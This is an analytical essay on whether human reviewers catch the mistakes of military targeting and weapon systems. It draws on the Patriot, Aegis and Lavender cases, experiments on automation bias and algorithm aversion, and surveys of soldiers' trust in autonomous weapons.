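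Aegis had supplied the correct altitude, which showed the aircraft climbing as an airliner would, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. This is nearly the reverse of the Tornado case, because the computer's data were right and the crew misread them. They were under great stress, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

The display may have contributed to the mistake because it did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments, in their heads or on paper. Ding interviewed an engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam and had argued fiercely with his boss to include an indicator for this. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew and assigned the old number to an American plane that was landing on a carrier. Anyone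 who asked for the altitude under the old number would then have received that of the American plane, which was descending. Investigators in 1988 favored "scenario fulfillment" as the explanation, which Arkin also cites, but later studies have challenged it.

A more recent case makes the Navy's approach look even less safe. On 22 December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed the first jet, whose crew ejected, and the other passed just behind the second, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had recently faced Houthi drones and cruise missiles, which put extra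 strain on its crew and equipment.

### People were present throughout

Soldiers were at the consoles during both Patriot shootdowns, which opponents of autonomous weapons often cite. The crew decided to fire on the Tornado, and in White's case a person gave the order that released the launchers. The shootdowns are therefore poor evidence that a human in the loop makes a weapon safe. Hawley says that officials have long claimed to meet a requirement for "positive human control" even when it amounts to little more than "a warm body" at the console.

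The Tornado met all the computer's criteria for a hostile missile, so Patriot would presumably have fired in automatic mode too. Near Karbala, a false track set off an automatic launch as soon as a launcher was ready. The soldiers failed to stop the system's misidentifications but did not cause them, so these incidents do not show that Patriot would have done better alone.

Even with working IFF and narrower criteria, the Patriot would need somebody to notice when it was wrong in a way its designers did not expect. A supporter of automation could reasonably argue that those two fixes were the right response to the Tornado case, and Hawley himself accepts that a mass attack by ballistic missiles would overwhelm people who tried to approve every shot.

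In 2003, Air Force commanders far senior to the Patriot operators finally stopped the firing. An operator had a minute to decide and saw one convincing track, while the commanders knew that Patriots had shot down two friendly jets in less than two weeks. Their order may have prevented a third shootdown, but three airmen had already died, and the troops were left with much weaker protection. Two shootdowns are too few to show whether a well-prepared operator could have caught the errors sooner, and psychologists have tried to find out by experiment.

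## Does the person in the loop catch the machine's mistakes?

Knowing roughly how good a human check has to be makes the experiments easier to interpret. A reviewer prevents wrong strikes by refusing targets, but will sometimes refuse a valid one.

### The price of a check

Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 targets, 20 of which are wrong, and a reviewer checks each one. She rejects half of the wrong targets. She also rejects 5% of the 980 correct ones, perhaps because the picture is blurred or the file seems to contain too little evidence. Her review prevents 10 wrong strikes and 49 correct ones.

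If a wrong strike does harm *W* and a missed one does harm *M*, the review reduces total harm when 10*W* is more than 49*M*, which means a wrong strike must be more than 4.9 times as bad as a missed one. Many commanders would accept the review when a wrong strike kills a family and a missed one lets a supply lorry escape until tomorrow. They might not accept it for a gun that shoots down rockets, because any rocket the reviewer lets through could hit a barracks.

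A tired reviewer might stop only 2 of the 20 wrong strikes and still refuse 5% of the right ones, which is 49 strikes. Her review would then be worthwhile only if a wrong strike were more than 24.5 times as bad as a missed right one. Someone who refused 5% of all proposals at random would also lose 49 right strikes and would stop one wrong strike, half as many as she would.

In general, let *q* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer stops, and *r* the share of good ones that she refuses. The review pays when

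*W*/*M* > *r*(1 − *q*) / (*cq*)

The reviewer's skill matters only through the ratio of *c* to *r*, which is how many times as likely she is to refuse a wrong target as a good one. If she is equally likely to refuse either, she does no better than someone who refuses strikes at random, no matter how many she stops.

A better machine makes the review harder to justify. If only 5 of the 1,000 targets are wrong and the reviewer still catches half, she stops 2.5 on average and loses about 50 good ones, so the threshold rises to about 20. She will probably also catch a smaller share of the wrong targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes an earlier survey of the research, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

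These sums treat every error separately, so they undervalue a reviewer who notices a shared flaw and halts the machine.

### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer short of time will probably skip the slowest checks, such as calling another unit or looking for a newer photograph, and be left with the machine's answer. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites research on time-critical systems which found that people relied more on automated advice when they had less time to decide.

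People also miss more when they watch for long periods in which little happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a clock face in small steps and report whenever it made a double jump. Within half an hour they were missing noticeably more of the jumps. People also miss things because they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A reviewer looking for 20 wrong targets in 1,000 is closer to the one-in-a-hundred condition.

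Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from cars. The 2024 paper in which Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis also covers Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which needs a driver to watch the road. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested it in 2016 and wrote that he had become so comfortable that he missed exits while absorbed in e-mails and calls. American safety regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role. These cases show that people who know they are supposed to supervise a machine can stop doing so, though not how often this happens.

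Even a rested reviewer with plenty of time may have only the information the machine had. Suppose that 12 of the 20 wrong targets are wrong because the database describes what a building was used for five years ago, and the other 8 because the software misread a picture. A reviewer with the file and the picture might catch 6 of the 8, and a second reviewer with the same material might catch one more. Adding reviewers won't catch the 12 database errors unless someone consults a source outside the file.

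Kahn and colleagues describe an extreme civilian case in which the British Post Office trusted the records of a faulty accounting system, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of local managers were stealing than that the software was at fault.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. Participants then usually received advice described as coming from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was right.

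People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with moderate knowledge and experience and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge.

But these percentages include switches to right answers, so not every switch was a mistake. The participants were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than tossing a coin. Many of them therefore had little to lose by taking advice. The experiment is decent evidence about who relies on a machine, but it doesn't show how often a competent reviewer would catch the machine's mistakes.

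Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) report more alarming results in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Each participant saw eight aerial pictures marked with enemy or civilian symbols, for 650 milliseconds apiece. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, and the participant could change it before choosing whether to fire a missile.

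When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. The robot disagreed at random, and because participants' first answers were usually right, its disagreements were usually wrong. Participants often changed their answers even though the robot had told them it could be wrong and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. A humanlike manner made little difference, since a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box still changed people's minds 65% of the time.

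Some of this deference was reasonable. Nobody told the participants how accurate the robot was or whether their previous answers had been right, and they could not look at the picture again. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. The people who stuck to their answers had been more confident in them from the start. The task does not resemble real military targeting, as Holbrook and colleagues say, but it does put participants in the position of a reviewer who has nothing to check the machine against.

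Soldiers may do better than civilians. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. They counted only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could work out the right answer. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Those are percentages of all the trials counted, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it, based on a statistical model, was about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

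The cadets were also better at recognizing the aircraft, with 77% correct in practice against 52%. The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. The model cannot show that training caused the gap, because West Point selects its students and these cadets had volunteered. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, Horowitz himself cautions that the cadets' training is probably not representative of today's average military.

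Kahn and colleagues also report that about 44% of the cadets' trials showed "algorithm aversion", the rejection of good advice from a machine. That figure is hard to accept as it stands, because the advice was right in only roughly half of the 516 trials, so 229 rejections would mean the cadets turned down nearly nine in ten pieces of good advice. The count seems to include cadets who had no reason to switch because their first answer already matched the advice. The researchers concede that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

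The best evidence against automation bias in soldiers is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. The team built a close replica of a real targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. They found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that this is a single study.

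The reported result shows that soldiers do not automatically obey a machine, but not whether they could pick out its mistakes, which is what a commander wants to know. People who approve fewer AI strikes across the board will stop more wrong ones, but also more right ones. If they stop the same share of each, they do no better than someone rejecting strikes at random.

Two smaller projects suggest the same thing. The Australian Army Research Centre found in realistic simulations that participants may not always give weight to an AI tool's output. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on military ethics, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. People seldom say they follow advice blindly, so the simulation participants' choices are better evidence.

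The results of these studies probably differ largely because the tasks were different. Holbrook's participants were working from a fading memory, with an adviser they thought was better than they were. The cadets could see the aircraft and had a guide to its features, and the Israeli soldiers were judging whether a strike was acceptable, which people may see as a decision for themselves more than for a computer. None of the experiments kept a reviewer at a screen for eight hours. In the aircraft and drone tests, people gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas someone reviewing a target list sees the machine's answer first.

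### The machine alone and the machine with a reviewer

Supporters of autonomy will ask whether the machine would have done better alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, mostly on civilian tasks, that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better, the people or the AI. The shortfall was fairly small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

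The results depended on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. People who were better than the AI also seem to have been better at knowing when to ignore it.

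That weakens the case for a human check on a machine that errs less often than its reviewer. But accuracy scores count a wrong strike and a missed one equally. In the example with 1,000 targets, the machine alone is correct on 98% of them. With the reviewer, there are 10 wrong strikes and 49 missed ones, so accuracy falls to 94.1%. A commander who considers a wrong strike ten times as bad as a missed one would still want the reviewer.

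*Fostering Human Learning Is Crucial for Boosting Human-AI Synergy* (Berger et al., 2025) reanalysed the same research and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Combinations of humans and AI did relatively better in experiments that told participants after each decision whether they had been right. Most of the experiments gave no such feedback, and reviewers in war often don't get it either. For example, a reviewer who approves a strike on a house may never learn who was inside.

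### Petrov, Gaza and Minab

The best-known case of a person catching a military computer's mistake occurred on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet early-warning bunker when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. His superiors would have had only minutes to decide on a response. Petrov correctly reported a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

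Unlike Holbrook's participants, Petrov had evidence from outside the computer. He told The Washington Post in 1999 that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new, and the ground radars showed nothing. Even so, he told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been completely sure. One success cannot show how often officers in his position would catch a false alarm, and the same reasoning would have led to disaster if the five missiles had been real.

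In *'Lavender': The AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza*, published in +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham (2024) drew on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the military knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

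If those numbers are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and checking each person's sex would have removed hardly any of the men among them. At 20 seconds per person, one officer could review the list in about 206 hours.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and its own directives. An article in JUSTICE, a legal journal, adds that in the Israeli military only a commander can make the final decision to use force. That rule doesn't fully answer the charge, because a commander can make the final decision in 20 seconds.

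Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers approved names within seconds were probably incorrect. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. If so, automation bias was not the main failure, because even a conscientious reviewer would have approved many wrong names under a rule that tolerated them. The Israeli military does not appear to have published how long reviews took or how many proposals its officers refused, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

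The finding that Israeli soldiers distrust AI advice does not settle whether the person in the loop catches the machine's mistakes either. The study cites the same reports of 20-second approvals, in a passage that a reader quotes on Schneier's blog. Soldiers who know they are being studied may take more care than officers working through a long list during a war.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons but not software that recommends targets to a commander. The department can therefore require elaborate reviews of an autonomous gun without applying any of them to a program that puts a building on a target list.

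The public findings on the school strike in Minab include little beyond the Pentagon's preliminary suspicion of an intelligence error. No published investigation appears to have established whether software suggested the building as a target, who reviewed it, or what the reviewer saw. The strike is therefore not yet evidence for or against human review.

### What makes a review work

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule for a mission if they notified Congress, and defences that must respond immediately would be exempt. The group argues that people understand almost nothing about a situation in under about three seconds, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. It bases this partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated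 cars.

Seeing where the other cars are is much easier than finding out who is in a building. The 20 seconds that +972 reported from Gaza is four times the proposed minimum. The group says its rule is necessary for real oversight but doesn't guarantee it. It also says that the Patriot crew in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds. The British inquiry put the time at a minute, and even that was not enough.

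A sensible minimum review time would depend on the kind of target, and for planned strikes it would be nearer half an hour than five seconds. Reviews that long would require more staff. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human team that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces fifty a day. At half an hour each, fifty targets need 25 hours of review a day, or four people working shifts of a little over six hours. An army that buys targeting software to save staff would have to use some of the staff it saved to review targets.

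Extra time only helps if the reviewer has evidence to check. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an earlier experiment on planning healthy meals. But Holbrook's own participants made their identifications before getting the robot's, and they still changed most of them when the robot gave a different answer. They needed a second look at the evidence, which for a reviewer of air strikes could mean a photograph taken that morning, a separate list of schools and hospitals, or a call to someone who can see the street.

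A second reviewer should work separately from the first, because two people who see the same confidently presented answer may catch few more mistakes than one person would. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes a test in which flight crews received wrong automated cues. They followed the wrong cues more often than crews with a paper checklist, and talked to each other less before deciding.

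The reviewer must also be able to refuse without being penalized for it. Her 49 mistaken refusals are easy to notice because the targets are still there and may attack later, while the 10 wrong strikes she prevented leave no trace. A commander who judges her by visible results will conclude that she is obstructive, and she will learn to approve more strikes. Kahn and colleagues warn of a similar danger in standing procedures that direct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Petrov, by his own account, was reprimanded for failing to fill in his logbook during the alarm.

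Training should include many cases where the machine is wrong, since a reviewer who has only seen it succeed won't know what a failure looks like. An army could continue this after training by adding invented bad targets to the daily list, as airports add images of fake weapons to luggage scans. Adding 80 to the 1,000 proposals would raise the share of wrong targets from 2% to about 9%. In the experiment with cluttered pictures, volunteers missed 16% of the tools when one picture in ten contained a tool, roughly half the share they missed when one in a hundred did.

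The planted targets would also let the reviewer's commander measure how often she catches errors. If she stopped 100 of 200 over a few weeks, he could be 95% confident that she catches between about 43% and 57% of errors like those. He would need a reliable way to remove the fakes before anyone fired at them, and he could plant only the kinds of error he had already thought of.

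## How do soldiers respond to machines that fail?

A human check is useful only if soldiers keep using the machine after they see it fail. The US Army sent three armed ground robots to Iraq in the summer of 2007. Within a year, it was keeping them behind sandbags instead of sending them on patrol, although they had not hurt anybody.

### SWORDS in Iraq

SWORDS was a bomb-disposal robot with a light machine gun on top. A soldier controlled it from a terminal and decided on every shot, so it was not an autonomous weapon. Kevin Fahey, the Army official responsible for ground combat systems, told a robotics conference that the turret had moved without a command (Magnuson, *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*). The gun had never fired by itself, but Fahey said that "everybody lost confidence in it".

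News sites reported this story very differently. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* said that the robots had apparently tried to aim at American troops, and that the Army had withdrawn them from combat until it could upgrade them. Fahey's words support only the claim that the gun moved when it shouldn't have.

Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe* reports that the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, called the story an "urban legend". A company spokeswoman said there had been only three uncommanded movements. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint caused another. In the third, a motor burnt out and the robot slid backwards down a hill. She said all three happened before the robot passed its safety certification, and that engineers had since fixed the wire and the joint. Fahey then wrote in an e-mail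 that SWORDS was still deployed.

Most of this is consistent, because a robot can be "deployed" without being sent on patrol. Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller vice president, told Magnuson that senior Army leaders had safety concerns about combat missions and had kept the robots in fixed positions. He asked why the Army didn't just put the gun on a tripod instead. Foster-Miller had a reason to play down the robots' faults but no reason to falsely claim that they stood idle, so Quinn is probably right about where they were.

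It is less clear that the faults put them there. If all three movements happened before the robot was certified safe, the Army's leaders evidently still had doubts after certification. Fahey blamed haste, saying the Army had developed SWORDS in response to an urgent request, without thorough engineering. Another problem, according to Quinn, was that nobody had worked out tactics for an armed robot, and nobody could until there were enough to train with.

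Fahey said one really bad accident might stop the Army from fielding any armed robot for 10 to 20 years. The Register quotes a comment from *Popular Mechanics* that the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft that can take off like a helicopter, killed 30 people in test flights and still entered service. By that comparison, the Army was much stricter with the robot. But the Pentagon had invested far more money in the Osprey, and people who board a test aircraft have accepted some risk of a crash, while an infantryman walking beside a robot hasn't agreed to the risk of its gun swinging towards him.

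### Do people forgive machines less?

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people give up on a machine more readily than on a person. In five experiments, 2,367 civilians made forecasts from real data, and a statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information. In three of the experiments, participants read about applicants to a business school and predicted how well each one had later done. In the other two, they predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers.

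In four of the experiments, the researchers showed each participant either how the model's forecasts had turned out, how a person's had, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or the person's. In most of the experiments, that person was the participant making the choice.

The model was always the better choice. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the business-school task and 90% to 97% larger in the airline task. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Most of those who had seen its results had no evidence that they could do better. Of the participants who saw both the model's and the person's results, 83% had seen the model outperform the person.

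In the first experiment, people who hadn't seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at 3.0 to 3.2 out of 5, while those who had seen it perform rated their confidence at 2.5 to 2.6. People made larger errors than the model, but seeing those errors barely changed their confidence in themselves. It was 2.7 among those who had seen no results and 2.5 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

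Part of the lost confidence was a sensible correction. In the largest experiment, people who had seen no results expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to place 17. The model actually placed about 6 correctly, and people about 2. Those who had seen both sets of results expected 16 and 9, roughly half as many but still far too many. By this measure, they learned as much from their own errors as from the model's. Oddly, even among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 63% bet on it if they had not seen its results and only 55% if they had.

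Commanders told Patriot crews that their system was reliable. A soldier who has heard this many times will probably be more shaken by the first failure than one who knew roughly how often to expect failures.

Dietvorst and colleagues had obtained weaker results in some earlier studies, so they repeated the first airline experiment with 1,036 people and found the effect again. This makes the finding more credible, though the same team ran both versions. The participants were also students and online workers with a few dollars at stake, with no lives depending on the model and no officer telling them to use it.

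*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to contradict this finding. It reports six experiments in which ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Both results can be true if people start out trusting algorithms and lose some of that trust when they see errors. This would fit Dietvorst's finding that participants who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the person.

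The kind of mistake a machine makes also affects how much people trust it. In a 2006 experiment, the psychologists Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had volunteers search for targets with an automated aid. Some of the aids missed targets that the volunteers could easily see. Volunteers with such an aid trusted it less, disagreed with it more often on difficult searches, and performed worse than volunteers whose aid failed only on difficult searches.

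Programs and people find different things hard, so a machine that misses an obvious tank may still be good at finding a hidden one. Soldiers naturally expect otherwise, because a human lookout who missed the obvious tank probably would miss the hidden one too. The airfield gun might mistake a seagull for a drone at noon, an error any private would find ridiculous, and still be much better than the private at spotting drones at night.

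### Restoring trust

Explaining why a machine might err can restore some of the trust that its errors destroy. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) showed students at Cameron University slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma. An automated aid helped the students judge whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. They considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers explained why the aid might err.

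The explanation also increased trust and reliance when the aid did not deserve them. A commander can therefore use a good briefing to get her soldiers to use a weapon again without improving the weapon. She needs their trust to match the weapon's reliability, and that requires an explanation somebody can check. An engineer can check "the solder joint broke" by opening every robot and looking at the joint. "The light confused it" is much harder to verify for a program that learned from examples, and it leaves unknown which other kinds of light will confuse the program.

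Giving people some control over an algorithm also makes them more willing to use it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three more experiments, in which people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

For weapons, this suggests that keeping a human in the loop can be worthwhile even if she catches few errors, because soldiers are more willing to use a machine they can overrule. Suppose a machine identifies 95% of objects correctly on its own, and an older method identifies 80%. The soldiers distrust the machine and use it for only 40% of their decisions, so their overall accuracy is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 80% = 86%. If the army then gives them a veto, they sometimes use it badly, which lowers the accuracy of the machine and soldier together to 93%. But they now use the machine for 90% of decisions, so overall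 accuracy rises to about 92%.

The figures are invented. One weakness of the argument is that a veto may make soldiers feel in control and trust the machine too much, as Patriot's crews did, when they should be watching it.

### What soldiers say

Most research on soldiers' trust consists of surveys about machines the respondents have never used. In early 2019, Galliott and Wyatt asked more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy whether they would deploy on a combat mission with robots with different degrees of independence (*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2020).

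In the survey, 3.3% of respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with a robot whose operator controlled every function. When the robot could use force in predefined areas according to preprogrammed rules, 51.7% were willing or somewhat willing. Only 13.2% were fully willing to deploy with a robot that could use force independently.

Galliott and Wyatt report that 41.9% of respondents in the navy, 48.2% in the army and 50% in the air force were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to serve beside fully autonomous weapons, which works out at about 47% overall. They conclude that a significant majority would refuse, but they get a majority only if they count people who were unsure.

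The trainees' reasons were mostly practical. About 86% called targeting accuracy an important concern and 83% safety, compared with 59% for accountability. The trainees were about 20 years old and had not yet commanded anyone, and the survey preceded the large-scale use of drones in Ukraine.

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed a more experienced group, officers at the Army and Naval war colleges. He gave each officer nine invented scenarios in which the Army used a new AI-enabled technology in a large war. The scenarios randomly varied nine features, including the technology's precision, its autonomy, and how many civilians died and soldiers survived because of it. After each scenario, the officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) converts to a scale from 0 to 1.

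| Change in the scenario | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| Control shared with a person to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| No regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
| Fewest to most civilian deaths | −0.31 |

The size of each effect depends on the range Lushenko chose, so the last row may not show that officers care much more about the harm a weapon does than about its accuracy. Going from two deaths at most to hundreds or thousands is a huge change, while "moderate" precision was already tolerable. Trust in fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, above the middle of the scale, so these officers were wary of autonomy but did not reject it outright.

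The officers' written comments were less moderate. "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," one wrote. Another wanted a strike system with no human to hold accountable to be more than 95% accurate. That standard is less demanding than it sounds, because the machine in the valley was right 99% of the time and half of its alarms were still false.

In an earlier Modern War Institute article about the same survey, Lushenko reports nearly 100 good responses and over 800 ratings. He warns that the officers do not represent the whole US military. He then gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets. The cadets trusted the technology more than the officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, especially ones that contributed a lot to the mission. The older officers may be more cautious because they have spent twenty years with equipment that breaks, though the survey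 cannot separate the effects of experience from those of age.

The article also cites 2017 research by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, which found that soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground trusted aircraft with a pilot aboard more than drones when troops were under fire. Drone operators disputed the finding. Drones have remote pilots, so a human in the loop was evidently not enough to reassure these soldiers. They may have wanted a pilot who shared some of the danger.

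Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues at the US Army's Armaments Center collected the views of more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, during exercises and online for *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). Some said they would never use a lethal autonomous weapon, while others would let AI identify and engage targets by itself. In written answers, soldiers asked for at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100%, with no chance of friendly fire.

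In a separate questionnaire, soldiers said how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its advice. The average answer was 70% to 80%. If a program's confidence scores are accurate, acting at 75% means being wrong one time in four, which seems to conflict with a demand for near-perfect identification. The answers may be compatible, because "acting" covered several steps before an attack as well as the attack itself. The average is also very uncertain, since only 22 people responded. But soldiers could easily take "75% confident" to mean something safer than it does, and they would then lose trust in the machine when it was wrong as often as its scores implied.

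To help them decide, these soldiers also asked for a weapon's past success and failure rates on similar missions, independent tests, and a chance to use it themselves in bad conditions. They worried about weather, batteries, lost connections and malfunctions, much as they would with any other equipment.

### What soldiers do

Someone who says he distrusts a weapon may still use it because he is ordered to or has nothing better. In their review *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See concluded that trust guides people's reliance on a machine but does not completely determine it. Galliott and Wyatt predict that a platoon that distrusts a robot will probably ignore it or leave it behind, regardless of doctrine. Their survey could not test this because the trainees only answered questions.

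A second Army project came closer to testing how soldiers respond to failure. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, gathered data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop war game to live firing. At the live-fire event, 18 soldiers in three groups used drones to drop training rounds on targets. The groups' drones varied in how well they worked, and the exercise ended when all three had broken. Six other soldiers tried an armed four-legged robot, but it malfunctioned before they could fire at the planned targets, and only four got a round of practice.

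The soldiers filled in questionnaires before training, after training and after using the weapons, so their answers could show how much a real breakdown reduces trust. Mezzacappa and colleagues have not yet reported this. They also have doubts about their questionnaire, because in answers from earlier events the questions did not group together as they would expect from a clear measure of trust.

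The best evidence of how soldiers respond to failures comes from war, and it is patchy. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of the small explosive drones flown by Ukrainian units did not reach their targets, yet the units kept flying them. These drones are cheap, their pilots sit well away from the target, and a drone that fails usually falls in a field without harming anyone on its own side.

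Yet Ukrainian soldiers have also abandoned drones. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that troops from Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 because the drones crashed and missed their targets. The Altius costs far more than the small drones, and the troops had other weapons. Soldiers seem to consider how much they lose when a weapon fails and what else they could use, as well as how often it fails. Two examples are too few to prove this, and in both, soldiers complained that the weapon did too little. The Air Force, by contrast, took away Patriot's authority to fire because it engaged targets it shouldn't have, after only two such errors.

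Soldiers can also change their minds. The analysts in Somalia had good reason to give up on Project Maven's first algorithms, but developers improved the software, and American forces now use Maven widely. If the analysts had pretended to be satisfied, the developers would have had less reason to fix the software.

### When is distrust a mistake?

Losing confidence after one harmless fault can be entirely reasonable. Suppose a commander receives a new armed robot and thinks there is a 10% chance that its makers rushed the work and left many hidden faults. A rushed robot has a 50% chance of moving by itself in any given month, and a sound one has a 1% chance. In the first month the robot moves by itself. By Bayes' rule, which tells people how to revise a probability when they get new evidence, the chance that she has a rushed robot is now

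0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85

One twitch of the turret has raised her estimate from 10% to 85%. Nobody was hurt, but she has learned that the robot probably has other faults she doesn't know about, and one of them might fire the gun.

A sergeant's mistake would usually change an officer's opinion of him much less than a robot's mistake would change her opinion of the robot. She has watched him for years and knows roughly what kinds of mistakes sergeants make. His mistake also gives her little reason to doubt other sergeants, whereas a fault in one robot may be present in every copy. She therefore has a sound reason to lose trust in a machine faster than in a person, even after errors that did equal harm.

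That reason hardly applies to the participants in Dietvorst's experiments. They had watched the model make 10 or 15 forecasts, its errors were mostly smaller than theirs, and a hidden fault could cost them a few dollars at most. When errors are familiar, separate and limited like this, people should choose whichever forecaster does better on average. If somebody checked a small surveillance drone's labels before any attack, soldiers who went back to a worse method because the drone had mislabelled a lorry would be making the same mistake as Dietvorst's participants.

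Even a reliable weapon can deserve distrust. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) separates trust in a machine's performance from moral trust. One targeting system could hit enemy vehicles every time without accounting for civilians nearby. Another might hit its targets less reliably because its designers made it hold fire when civilians were near. Wood argues that the two systems can't be ranked on a single score, and that peacekeepers could reasonably refuse a drone that an army in a major war would value.

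He recommends that soldiers think of themselves as "handlers" of autonomous systems, somewhat like dog handlers. An advantage of this approach is that it bases trust on long experience with a particular system, which is also what the American soldiers asked for. But the comparison is flawed because a drone, unlike a dog, can change its behaviour overnight after a software update. A handler who has worked with a drone for a year may know very little about the new version.

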